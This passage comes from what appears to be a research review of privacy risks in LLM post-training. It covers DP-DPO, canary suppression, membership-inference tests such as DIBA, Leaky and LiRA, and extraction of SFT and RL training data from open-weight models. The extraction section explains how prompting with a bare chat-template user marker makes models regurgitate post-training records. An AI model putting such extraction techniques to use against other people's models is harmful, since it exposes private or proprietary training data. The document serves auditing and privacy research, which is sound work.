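At ε = 1, accuracy falls by at most 2.7 points. At ε = 0.5, it falls by 5 to 6 points on Anthropic HH, a large share of DPO's gain there over the 50 expected from guessing. The average margin shrinks more than the accuracy. On Anthropic HH at ε = 0.5, Pythia's margin was 0.11, compared with 0.31 under ordinary DPO.

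The difference was less noticeable in the models' own answers. GPT-4.1 preferred answers from PrivDPO at ε = 0.5 to those from ordinary DPO 40 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. PrivDPO did better than randomised response in every setting, though on Anthropic HH at ε = 0.5 its accuracy was only 1 to 2 points higher.

Protecting the whole record reduces accuracy far more. Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B with DP-SGD, the standard method, which limits each record's gradient and adds noise to every parameter. Accuracy on Anthropic HH was only 55 per cent even at ε = 16, a guarantee that allows the odds to change by a factor of almost nine million. Training also took six times as long.

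PrivDPO's guarantee covers one label for one epoch. Three epochs at ε = 0.5 add up to ε = 1.5. For a person who contributed 40 comparisons, about the average in the PRISM dataset, the combined guarantee for one epoch is ε = 20, which is too weak to be useful in practice. An attacker may therefore be able to infer this person's politics from all 40 choices, even without being able to tell how they judged one question about immigration.

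### Training a model to withhold a secret

Developers can also use preference data to discourage a model from disclosing private information. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) made synthetic records in which the rejected answer discloses an invented identifier and the chosen answer doesn't. They mixed these pairs with 1,000 ordinary pairs from Anthropic HH, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and trained with DPO for 100 steps.

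The 100 identifiers served as canaries. Yang and colleagues gave each model the beginning of an identifier and measured the average log-probability per token of the rest. They also used a version of PREMIA based on differences in log-probability instead of raw ratios, which avoids the weakness described earlier. This version compared records the model had trained on with records from the same pool that, by chance, were never drawn during training. The table gives averages over three runs of Gemma 2 2B.

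| Privacy pairs in the pool | Canary log-probability per token | AUROC, all records | AUROC, helpfulness | AUROC, harmlessness | AUROC, privacy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.3 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | – |
| 269 | −11.8 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 538 | −12.6 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 1,076 | −31.9 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

When Yang and colleagues added privacy pairs, both the canaries' probability and the overall AUROC fell. As they added more, the canaries' probability kept falling, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.6. With the most privacy pairs, the helpfulness and harmlessness records were as easy to detect as with none.

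Pooling different kinds of record can lower an AUROC even when no individual record is better protected. Suppose half the records are privacy pairs, and all of them score higher than the ordinary records, whether or not the model trained on them. Within each group, the AUROCs would be 0.49 and 0.81, as in the last row. Across groups, the AUROC would be 1 for trained privacy pairs against untrained ordinary records, and 0 for trained ordinary records against untrained privacy pairs. The average of these four values is 0.575, close to the measured 0.60.

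The dip in the middle rows could be real, but each group had only 17 to 55 trained records per run, and the results varied widely between runs.

Less disclosure doesn't mean less memorisation here. The model trained without privacy pairs never saw the identifiers, so it can't have memorised them, yet it gave them the highest probability of any model. The other models gave them a lower probability because DPO had trained them to avoid such text. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so choosing tokens uniformly at random would give an average log-probability of about −12.5 per token. A value of −31.9 means the model was strongly avoiding the identifiers. The low extraction rate after DPO in the hospital study was ambiguous for the same reason.

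The models may have learned a general rule against disclosing anything that looks like an identifier. Each run seems to have trained on only about 100 records, and in the smallest mixture about 20 of those would have been privacy pairs. Most identifiers would then not have been in the training data, yet the average over all 100 still fell sharply. The test also couldn't distinguish trained privacy pairs from untrained ones (AUROCs were near 0.5), which fits a general rule.

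If a model instead suppressed the identifiers from its training data more than similar new ones, the suppression would reveal which identifiers it was trained on. An attacker with access to the model from before DPO could try many candidates and look for the ones whose probability had fallen most. Yang and colleagues did not hold out any identifiers to test this, but their smallest mixture happened to contain only 83 of the 100, so comparing those 83 with the other 17 would be a first test.

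## Extracting post-training data from open-weight models

The tests so far all start from a record the tester already has. Barbero and colleagues started without one and tried to make open-weight models output their post-training data. The outputs included close variants of SFT records and exact copies of questions used in reinforcement learning. Someone with access to an open-weight model can therefore recover much of the style of its post-training data and some of the wording. The study is much weaker evidence of how many individual records a model memorised, or at which stage of training. It also didn't try to extract preference records.

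### Letting the model write the user's question

A chat model reads conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, in which special tokens mark where the user's message and the model's answer begin. Developers usually introduce these tokens in post-training, so nearly all the text that follows them in training is post-training data. Barbero and colleagues gave OLMo 2 13B only the user marker, with no message after it, and the model generated a question and usually an answer too.

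Anyone who runs an open-weight model can carry out this attack. Companies that offer closed models insert the markers themselves, which blocks the simple version of it. An earlier project, Magpie, used the same method to produce synthetic training data, and its developers suspected that some of the output was real training data.

The marker made a modest difference. The average similarity between an output and the nearest training record was 0.892 with the marker and 0.857 when the model received only the token that starts a document.

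SFT usually leaves the prompt out of the loss, so it is odd that a model should recite users' questions at all. Barbero and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. If Q is the question, A the answer and η the learning rate, one training step on the answer changes the question's log-probability by roughly:

change in log π(Q) ≈ η · [∇log π(A given Q)] · [∇log π(Q)]

The product of the two gradients is positive when the weight changes that make the answer more likely also make the question more likely. This could easily happen with maths solutions, which often restate the problem. But nobody measured these gradients, and a simpler possible explanation is that the same questions appear in the pre-training data, where the loss covers every token.

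### Comparing meaning instead of wording

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Barbero and colleagues used Google's gemini-embedding-001 to make one vector for each of OLMo 2's roughly 939,000 SFT records, treating the question and answer as one text. They also made a vector for each output and found the record with the most similar vector. They counted an output as memorised if the similarity was at least 0.95, where 1 means the vectors are identical. They chose this threshold by hand after reading examples.

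For comparison, they scored 100,000 outputs by edit distance, with a threshold of 0.9, and found hardly any matches. They found many more with embeddings and a million outputs. They conservatively estimate that string comparison misses at least nine in ten matches. The paper shows both sets of scores as histograms but doesn't state what percentage of outputs passed either threshold.

Their examples show what the embedding scores reward. The string scores in the table are the highest that each output reached with any record.

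| Output | Nearest record by embedding | Embedding score | String score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find y if 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 = y | Same question and solution, different wrong options | 0.986 | 0.699 |
| Find a loan from three years' interest | Almost the same question, with added options and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Emily was 54 inches tall and outgrew her brother | Emily was 55 inches tall and outgrew her sister | 0.95 | 0.68 |
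| Five equations to solve | Six different equations in a similar layout | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The first example is convincing. Both texts give 5184 as the correct option, and both solutions lose the superscripts in 12³ × 6⁴, writing it as "(12)3 x 64". A model that solved the problem from scratch would be unlikely to make that error. The edit-distance score is low mainly because the wrong options differ.

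The loan question scores only 0.43 by edit distance because the record also contains options and reasoning that the output lacks. Google's sliding window, which compares a short text with each part of a longer one, would have scored this match much higher. Part of the tenfold difference therefore comes from the crude string test.

None of the five equations in the output appears in the matched record, and the model solved all five correctly. The two texts share only a layout and phrases such as "Solve this plz". Barbero and colleagues deliberately count patterns and templates as memorisation, and a competitor might well find such a template useful. But the model could have learned the template from many records, so the match doesn't show that it retained anything specific to this one.

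Embedding scores are also poor at detecting a changed answer. In another example, the output repeats a question about discounted sarees word for word and scores 0.98, but the recorded answer is 342, while the output gives option 338 and then a calculation that comes to 324. With preference data, an embedding score could easily match an output to a record without showing whether the output contains the chosen or the rejected answer.

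### How the measure changes the count

Code allows a stricter test of meaning because a tester can run it. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave models the opening of a function from their training data and let them write the rest. A coding agent then ran the original and the new version on about ten inputs. The two counted as functionally equivalent if at least 80 per cent of the results agreed.

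As in Google's study, a function counted as memorised only if a reference model failed to reproduce it. The reference models were mostly earlier checkpoints of the same models that hadn't yet trained on that data. By this test, 0.3 to 1.0 per cent of functions were reproduced almost word for word, and 0.3 to 3.4 per cent were reproduced with the same behaviour but different wording.

The two measures also picked out largely different functions. For OLMo 3 32B, text comparison missed 92.2 per cent of the functions that the behavioural test found, which supports the claim that string matching misses a lot. Of the functions that matched in wording, 66.9 per cent didn't behave the same way. But a looser measure needs a control, because on C code the reference model already wrote an equivalent function in 6.3 per cent of cases.

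Meeus and colleagues also tested whether measures that take less work could replace running the code. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the best language-model judge found 68 per cent of the equivalent functions, while text measures found 26 to 29 per cent. Embedding measures also did substantially worse than the best judge. Only about 2 per cent of the functions were truly equivalent, so among 10,000 functions even the best judge would find about 134 of the 197 equivalent ones and wrongly flag 98 others. These tests used other embedding models, and small errors matter more in code than in prose, since one wrong constant can change every result. Still, the results are a reason to distrust an uncalibrated threshold of 0.95.

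Functions for which a model reproduced the behaviour but not the code had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning in the training data, compared with 14 for ordinary functions. The model may therefore have learned the logic from the whole group. Similarly, Barbero and colleagues noticed that OLMo 2 was more likely to reproduce SFT records if similar texts appeared in its earlier training data.

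### The missing control

Each output from OLMo 2 can match any of about 939,000 records, and only its best score counts. In a narrow field such as school arithmetic, a newly invented question will often be close to at least one of them. Without a control, nobody can tell how many of the matches above 0.95 arose this way.

One published method counts a text as memorised if a prompt shorter than the text can make the model produce it. The method succeeds with Llama 2 13B on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But Cooper and colleagues also got it to succeed on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Calibrating the threshold on comparable unseen texts, as they did with Wikipedia passages, guards against such false matches.

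For the SFT experiment, researchers could split the records into two random halves, keeping near-duplicates together, train a model on one half, and then search both halves for the nearest match to each output. If 1,000 outputs scored above 0.95 and about 500 of them were closest to a record in the unseen half, the model would have learned the general patterns in the data and little about individual records. If 900 were closest to a training record, that would be strong evidence of memorisation.

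### Questions from reinforcement learning

The second model in the study was Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (*Open-Reasoner-Zero*, 2025) trained it with PPO directly from the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B, without an SFT stage or a KL penalty. The model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a program gave each answer a reward of 1 if its final result was correct and 0 otherwise. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses no preference records or reward model. The experiment therefore tests whether a policy can recite its training prompts and does not measure memorisation of preferences.

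Barbero and colleagues prompted the model with the instructions that come before each question in its template and sampled 100,000 continuations. The model usually wrote a question, then its reasoning and an answer. Some of the questions were exact copies of training questions, though the paper doesn't report how many. One was to find the quotient of (3z⁴ − 4z³ + 5z² − 11z + 2)/(2 + 3z). A model would almost never produce those coefficients by chance, so an exact copy is much better evidence that it had memorised a particular question than a high embedding score is.

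They also compared the probabilities of the training questions before and after reinforcement learning. Many of the probabilities increased, some from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. If those probabilities apply to the prompt used for sampling, the chance of such a question appearing at least once in 100,000 samples rises from about one in a million to 63 per cent.

This doesn't show that the model memorised these questions during reinforcement learning. Training may have raised the probability of competition-style maths problems in general after these instructions, including problems the model never saw. The analysis includes no unseen problems for comparison.

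### Where the copied questions came from

Hu and colleagues drew their questions largely from public sources, including the MATH dataset and past AIME competitions, so Qwen2.5 may have memorised many of them in pre-training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, by giving models the first 60 per cent of each problem and checking whether greedy decoding reproduced the rest exactly.

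| Test set | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC competition problems | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5 completed many of the older problems but none of the newest, as one would expect if it had memorised problems available before its release. MATH-500 consists of test problems and may not overlap with Open-Reasoner-Zero's training questions, but the training questions were just as easy to find online.

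Reinforcement learning can also make previously memorised data easier to extract without causing new memorisation. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested three models on 200 email addresses of Enron employees from a public archive, excluding addresses that a model could guess from the person's name. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on about 1,000 factual questions that contained no email addresses.

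After this training, the share of addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 could produce rose from 15.5 to 37 per cent, and the share for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.5 to 5 per cent. Zhang and Mireshghallah plot the control results throughout training for only one model, which never produced any of 100 invented addresses, so it wasn't simply guessing more. The increases are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the paper reports each model's peak recall during training. But reinforcement learning can't have taught the models addresses that weren't in its data.

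The exact copies from Open-Reasoner-Zero are therefore most likely questions that Qwen2.5 memorised in pre-training and that reinforcement learning made easier to extract. This would also explain why a policy in Google's code-completion study memorised fewer than 0.5 per cent of newly written prompts. Reinforcement learning may still have strengthened the model's memory of particular questions. Researchers could test this by training on half of a set of new questions and comparing how much the probability of each half rises. A quicker first check would be to give the original Qwen2.5 the same instructions and count how many training questions it reproduces.

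### Training new models on the extracted text

Barbero and colleagues also tested whether extracted data is useful. They collected about 930,000 generated examples and used Gemini 2.5 to filter and process them. They then used SFT to train one copy of OLMo 2 7B on the result and another on the original SFT data. The table gives both models' scores in per cent.

| Benchmark | Original data | Extracted data |
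|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| PopQA (facts) | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 59.5 | 59.2 |

Training on the extracted data worked about as well overall as training on the original data, except for following precise instructions. This is a concern for developers who want to protect an expensive dataset, because a competitor could get much of the dataset's benefit from the finished model.

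But the result is weak evidence of memorisation, because training one model on another's outputs (distillation) can pass on skills even when no output repeats the first model's training data. If researchers removed all outputs that closely matched a training record and the scores stayed the same, the benefit could not depend on those matches.

In the reinforcement learning version, the team first trained Qwen2.5 7B on 57,000 of the Open-Reasoner-Zero questions. They sampled 100,000 examples from the resulting model, removed faulty ones with Gemini 2.5 and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5 7B on 57,000 of the rest. The new model performed comparably to the first on four maths benchmarks, according to a chart without exact scores.

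One of those benchmarks was MATH-500, where a model may not need good training data to improve its score. When Wu and colleagues trained the closely related Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its MATH-500 score still rose noticeably. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards reliably improved performance.

### The DPO records that nobody has tried to extract

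After SFT, OLMo 2 was trained with DPO on 378,000 preference records and then with RLVR on 29,900 examples. Barbero and colleagues targeted the SFT data in their OLMo 2 experiments. Later extraction studies of OLMo models have looked at pre-training data. Meeus and colleagues tested code from the late part of OLMo 3's pre-training, and Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched the rest of its pre-training corpus. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tried to extract the public DPO data of an OLMo or Tülu model.

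Repeating the embedding search on the DPO records would be easy, but the matches would be hard to interpret. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the post-training recipe that OLMo 2 builds on, reports experiments with preference data that reuses prompts from the SFT data. If the OLMo 2 records also share prompts, a question that matches a DPO record may have come from SFT. *Tulu 3* also found that including answers written by the SFT model improved DPO results. A model's later outputs will resemble its own earlier answers whether or not it memorised them during DPO.

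The released SFT version of OLMo 2 would be a useful control. A tester could draw the same number of samples from it and from the DPO version, then compare how often each matches DPO records whose prompts are not in the SFT data. Extra matches after DPO would still not prove memorisation, because DPO might only have moved the model's style closer to the chosen answers. Retraining with some preference records held out would distinguish the two explanations. Rejected answers might not appear in the samples at all, since DPO tends to make them less likely.

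Sampling without a question also favours text that appears many times. Barmina and colleagues found that OLMo 3 32B reproduced more training text with no prompt than when given the first 50 tokens of training documents. Most of the text models reproduced without a prompt was duplicated licences, code and templates. A preference record that appears only once, like the one about the wedding toast, could easily be missing from a million samples. Testing for it would require giving the model the recorded question and measuring the probabilities of both answers.

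## What reinforcement learning leaves behind when no answer is copied

Reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own answers, so it could change how the policy responds to a prompt without making any recorded answer noticeably more or less likely. Researchers have looked for such changes mainly in models trained by RLVR, where a program checks the answers. These models behave differently on their training prompts, even when tests based on recorded answers detect almost nothing.

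### What RLVR isolates

RLVR needs only questions and their final answers. It uses no worked solutions, preference records or reward model, so if training on a question changes the policy's behaviour, the reinforcement learning itself must be the cause. In RLHF, the cause could also be an earlier SFT stage or something the reward model memorised.

RLVR uses no preference labels, so studying it can't show whether a policy stores which answer a user preferred. "Member" also has a narrower meaning in RLVR, covering only prompts used to train the policy. A test for these prompts wouldn't find RLHF records used only to train the reward model. RLVR also has no learned reward model that could cause memorisation by favouring wording it has memorised, as can happen in RLHF.

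### Comparing a model with its earlier self

*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called divergence-in-behaviour auditing (DIBA). The tester starts with a question but no recorded answer, and samples eight solutions from the model before RLVR and eight from the model after it.

DIBA first compares how often the earlier model and the trained model are right. If the earlier model solves the question in two of eight attempts and the trained model in seven, their scores are 0.25 and 0.875.

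It then measures how far training has moved the probabilities of the tokens in the trained model's own solutions. Let r be a token's probability under the earlier model divided by its probability under the trained model. The token's drift is:

drift = r − log r − 1

The drift is zero if the probability hasn't changed and positive otherwise. If training raised a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.8, r is 0.5 and the drift is 0.19. DIBA averages this over all tokens and solutions. It also measures how much more likely the solutions have become overall, with and without dividing by their compressed size. The division corrects for repetitive text. A classifier combines these signals into one score.

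The test requires token probabilities from both models, a program that checks answers, and example questions already known to be in or out of the training data, which are used to train the classifier. In the main experiments, these questions came from the same source as the training data. An outsider would rarely have such questions, so Liu and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound.

They trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters on competition maths problems, and took members and non-members from the same test set. They trained with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant that drops the KL penalty and skips questions whose sampled solutions are all right or all wrong. For comparison, they ran 13 versions of older tests, some scoring the recorded solution and others the model's own solutions. The table gives AUROCs, and its last three columns split the questions by how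 the models performed on them before and after training.

| Model | Best older test | DIBA, all questions | Always solved | Never solved | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 3B, DAPO | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 7B, DAPO | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.94 |

DIBA works best on questions that the model was still learning to solve. GRPO gives each solution an advantage equal to its reward minus the average reward for that question, divided by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the rewards do not change the policy. A question that the model could already solve may therefore have been in the training data without leaving a detectable trace.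 This problem may be smaller in RLHF, because a reward model rarely gives several different answers exactly the same score.

False positives came mainly from easy questions outside the training data. RLVR had made the model better at maths in general, so it succeeded on these about as often as on training questions.

Much of DIBA's advantage over the older tests seems to come from checking whether answers are correct. The trained model's success rate had the highest AUROC of any single signal, while an older test that measured the rise in the probability of the model's own solutions scored only 0.50 to 0.57. This makes DIBA hard to apply to RLHF, because no program can mark an open-ended reply, such as one about a champagne toast, as correct. A tester with access to the reward model could use its scores instead, but Liu and colleagues did not try this and describe preference training as outside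 the test's scope.

DIBA reportedly found between 7 and 15 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The test set had only 508 questions, including the members, which is too few to establish such a low rate.

The main models trained for 60 epochs with 16 solutions per question, or 960 attempts at each question. DIBA performed near chance early in training and improved as the gap between rewards on training and unseen questions widened. But on tasks that involved following precise instructions or calling software tools, the AUROC was about 0.7 after only two epochs. Strengthening the KL penalty by raising its coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered the AUROC for the larger GRPO model only from 0.75 to 0.73.

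### SFT and RLVR on the same maths problems

To compare SFT with RLVR, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained copies of Qwen2-7B on problems from MATH-500. They chose 64 members and 64 non-members that the model solved in some but not all of 32 attempts. For RLVR, they mixed the members with 576 other problems and sampled 32 solutions per problem in each epoch. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, with a bonus of 0.05 for using the required answer format. The SFT models saw each member as often as the RLVR models did, but trained on its worked solution.

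The table gives the AUROC of two tests that use the probability of the worked solution, one based on all its tokens and one on its least likely tokens.

| Training | All tokens | Least likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| SFT, one epoch | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| SFT, two epochs | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| RLVR, one epoch | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| RLVR, two epochs | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Members were easy to detect after two epochs of SFT, but two epochs of RLVR made them almost no easier to detect. With so few problems, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05. But Dai and colleagues scored the same problems before and after training, which removes much of this uncertainty. For the test on all tokens, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in AUROC after two epochs of RLVR is −0.009 to +0.016.

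Two epochs of RLVR raised the loss on the worked solutions by 0.56 nats. The increase was the same for members and non-members, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

The models' own solutions gave a different result. The team sampled 32 solutions to each problem and measured the share with the correct answer.

| | Members | Non-members | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.009 |
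| After RLVR | 0.170 | 0.088 | 0.082 |

The gap grew ninefold, but this is much weaker evidence than the likelihood result. Each group provided 2,048 solutions, but solutions to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample is closer to 64. The 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.008 to 0.159, is centred on about 0.083, so it seems to describe the final gap rather than its growth. Subtracting the initial gap of 0.009 would move the lower end to about zero.

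Accuracy on non-members fell by 4.4 percentage points while accuracy on members rose by 2.9, so the fall accounts for more than half of the widening in the gap. Memorising the members could explain the rise, but it does not obviously explain the fall. The small gain on members is also surprising, because average accuracy on all the training problems rose by about 17 points. Repeating the experiment with the two groups swapped would show whether the gap comes from training on the members or from differences between the two sets of problems.

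Even a reliable gap between group averages wouldn't identify individual members. Dai and colleagues don't report an AUROC for accuracy, and many non-members could have had higher accuracy than many members. The study shows convincingly that a test suited to SFT can fail to detect RLVR training, but it gives only a rough idea of what such a test misses.

They also trained a linear classifier to predict each token of the worked solution from the model's internal state, and measured how well the model's own output layer predicted the token from the same state. In the deep layers, the advantage for members over non-members after SFT was 0.04 nats for the classifier and 0.18 nats for the output layer. After RLVR, the advantages were only 0.002 and 0.03 nats. But both measures depend on the worked solution, so they could miss a change in how the model solves the problem in its own words. *LaRA*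 (2026) instead measures how much a model's representations shift under perturbation. In a reasoning model called LIMR, the shifts were larger for examples from the reinforcement learning data.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation provides the strongest evidence that a policy can retain traces of a record without becoming more likely to produce the recorded answer. In this method, a student model trains on answers it writes itself, as in reinforcement learning. A teacher model receives the question and the recorded answer, and gives a probability for every possible next token at each position in the student's answer. The student learns to match those probabilities but is never shown the recorded answer.

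In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) trained 15 students this way on maths, medical questions or programming, with roughly four to eight passes over the data. They tested each student on 512 members and 512 non-members. For each record, their attack, Leaky, samples eight new answers from the student and compares each token's probability under the student with its probability under eight reference models. The attacker trains these reference models the same way as the student, but without the records under test.

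At each token, Leaky subtracts the highest log-probability among the reference models from the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the highest reference model gives it 0.3, the gap is +0.69. Leaky counts positive gaps in full and multiplies negative gaps by 0.04, because the clearest sign of membership is a token to which the student gives a higher probability than all eight reference models do. In one maths student, only about 7 per cent of tokens had a positive gap, so averaging over whole answers would have hidden much of the signal.

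Leaky's AUROC averaged 0.875, while the best older test for each student averaged 0.614. Lu and colleagues also ran the older tests on the new answers that Leaky uses, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the answers from that of the reference models. The table gives averages over the 15 students.

| Student's probabilities compared with | Recorded answer | New answers |
|---|---|---|
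| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| The model before distillation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Eight models trained without the record | 0.59 | 0.83 |

The last row uses InfoRMIA, an older test. New answers made no difference without the eight reference models, and the reference models helped only a little with the recorded answers. The model before distillation is a poor substitute for the reference models, because distillation on other records also raises many of the same probabilities.

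As a check, the team replaced a maths student model with one of the reference models, which had trained on none of the records. The AUROC was then between 0.49 and 0.53, so the attack wasn't exploiting some other difference between members and non-members.

A near-chance PREMIA score of 0.52 for a PPO policy doesn't show that the policy retained nothing. PREMIA compares the probabilities of recorded answers under the policy and an earlier model. A similar comparison averaged 0.50 on the distilled students, although other tests showed that they had retained a great deal.

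It doesn't show that the policy retained anything either. The teacher is given the recorded answer and provides detailed feedback on every token, while a reward model usually gives one score for a whole answer, so leakage from RLHF could be far lower. When the teacher was a frozen copy of the student that could see the recorded answer, Leaky's AUROC after 100 training steps was 0.70, compared with 0.88 for a larger teacher. This suggests that leakage depends heavily on the feedback.

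Leaky also takes a lot of compute, because the attacker must train eight models, and it requires knowing how the developer trained the student. A version that uses only the student's most likely next token, without its probability, still had AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.85. DIBA scored only 0.47 to 0.62 on the same students, so a behavioural test that works for one kind of training may fail for another.

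### Policies trained with a learned reward model

At least one study has applied a behavioural test to a policy trained by PPO with a learned reward model. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about RLVR, but an appendix covers Llama-3-8B-Instruct models trained on the preference dataset UltraFeedback.

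Tao and colleagues' test, Self-Critique, is meant to find prompts that the model can answer in only one way. The tester takes the model's most likely answer, shows it to the model and asks for a different approach. At each token of both answers, the tester measures the model's entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when one is much more likely than the rest. The score is the similarity between the two sequences of entropies, multiplied by the ratio of the shorter answer's length to the longer's. A high score suggests that the model couldn't change its approach, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign that it trained on the prompt.

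Self-Critique had an AUROC of 0.62 on both the PPO model and a DPO model. On the PPO model, five older tests scored between 0.40 and 0.58. These results are weak evidence that the PPO policy retained something about its training prompts. An AUROC of 0.40 is as far from chance as 0.60, so reversing the worst older test would have done almost as well as Self-Critique. The appendix also omits how many records the team tested and which records trained the reward model.

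A later comparison casts further doubt on the method. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, ran Self-Critique on eight RLVR models and got an average AUROC of 0.51. Four of these models followed Tao and colleagues' own design for logic puzzles. Self-Critique scored between 0.43 and 0.54 on these four, compared with the 0.63 to 0.67 that Tao and colleagues had reported.

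Zhang and colleagues propose a simpler test that needs only the model's text. The test samples 32 answers to a prompt and finds the edit distance from each answer to its nearest neighbour. The score is the average of the ten smallest distances, and a low score suggests that the model trained on the prompt. AUROC averaged 0.70 over the eight models and was 0.75 for Open-Reasoner-Zero, the model that reproduced some of its training questions word for word.

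However, for Open-Reasoner-Zero and the three other publicly released models, the non-members came from different benchmarks than the members, including hard competition problems. Harder problems may lead to more varied solutions whether or not the model has trained on them. Paraphrasing one model's training questions lowered the AUROC only from 0.72 to 0.71, but paraphrasing would not remove a difference in difficulty. On the four logic-puzzle models, where members and non-members were more alike, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.80.

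This test needs neither a correct answer nor token probabilities, so anyone could run it on an RLHF policy. If the policy gave almost the same reply to the wedding question 32 times, while its replies to similar unseen questions varied, the developer may well have used the question in reinforcement learning. But the test couldn't show whether the user had preferred the juice answer or the champagne answer.

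## How to measure the difference fairly

None of the studies described so far trained the same model on the same records with SFT, DPO, IPO and RLHF and then ran the same tests on each resulting model. The Google study switched to a different model for IPO, and the Amazon study used a higher learning rate for DPO than for SFT. A fair comparison needs training runs that differ only in the method, and a membership test sensitive enough to detect the memorisation each method causes.

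### LiRA

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), introduced in 2021, is the usual choice when a tester has the resources to train many models. For example, a tester might use it to find out whether a developer trained a DPO model on the wedding record.

1. The tester collects a pool of similar records, adds the wedding record, and trains many reference models by DPO, each on a random half of the pool. About half of the models train on any given record, so one set of models serves the whole pool.
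2. The tester calculates a score for the wedding record under each reference model. For ordinary text, this is usually the loss. For DPO, a natural score is the gap h, the change since before DPO in the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected answer's.
3. The tester fits one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on the record and another to the scores from models that didn't.
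4. The tester measures the gap in the developer's model and compares how likely it is under the two distributions.

In an invented example, the gap averages 12 nats (standard deviation 3) in models that trained on the record and 4 nats (standard deviation 2) in models that didn't. The developer's model has a gap of 10 nats. The density at 10 is 0.106 for the first group and 0.0022 for the second, so this gap is 48 times as likely if the developer trained on the record.

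LiRA corrects for records that are easy to judge. If one answer is obviously better, every DPO model may have a gap of 10, whether or not it was trained on that record, and the likelihood ratio will be close to one. PREMIA, the test by Feng and colleagues, can't make this correction with a single reference model from before DPO, because that model can't be used to estimate how DPO on other records would have changed the gap.

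A version of LiRA that needs less compute uses only models that never trained on the record. In the example, such a model would show a gap of 10 or more about once in 740 times. A tester would therefore flag the record at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent but not at 0.1 per cent.

These figures depend on the scores being normally distributed. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) explains that a likelihood ratio test is the most powerful test available, but that LiRA may be less powerful if the scores aren't normally distributed. A gap of 10 is three standard deviations above the average for models that didn't train on the record. A gap this large or larger would occur about once in 740 times if the scores were normally distributed, but could occur as often as once in ten times with an arbitrary distribution.

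*Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks* (ICLR 2026) introduces LiRA-J, a version of LiRA for preference records. According to its abstract, it compares the most common post-training approaches across a range of datasets and model families, finds privacy risks, and examines how regularisation and other factors affect them. LiRA-J may use a different score from the gap in the wedding example, which is only one way to adapt LiRA to preferences.

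Training the reference models takes the most compute. *Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference* (Zhang, Bertran and Roth, 2024) replaces them with small models that predict the score a text would get from a model that hadn't trained on it. The tester flags the text if its real score is well above the prediction. Ensembles of these small models, with 125 or 160 million parameters each, matched or beat LiRA on fine-tuned models with up to seven billion parameters, using as little as 6 per cent of the compute. However, the paper's LiRA tests on WikiText used only four reference models, and none of its experiments involved preference data.

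### How much a strong test finds in language models

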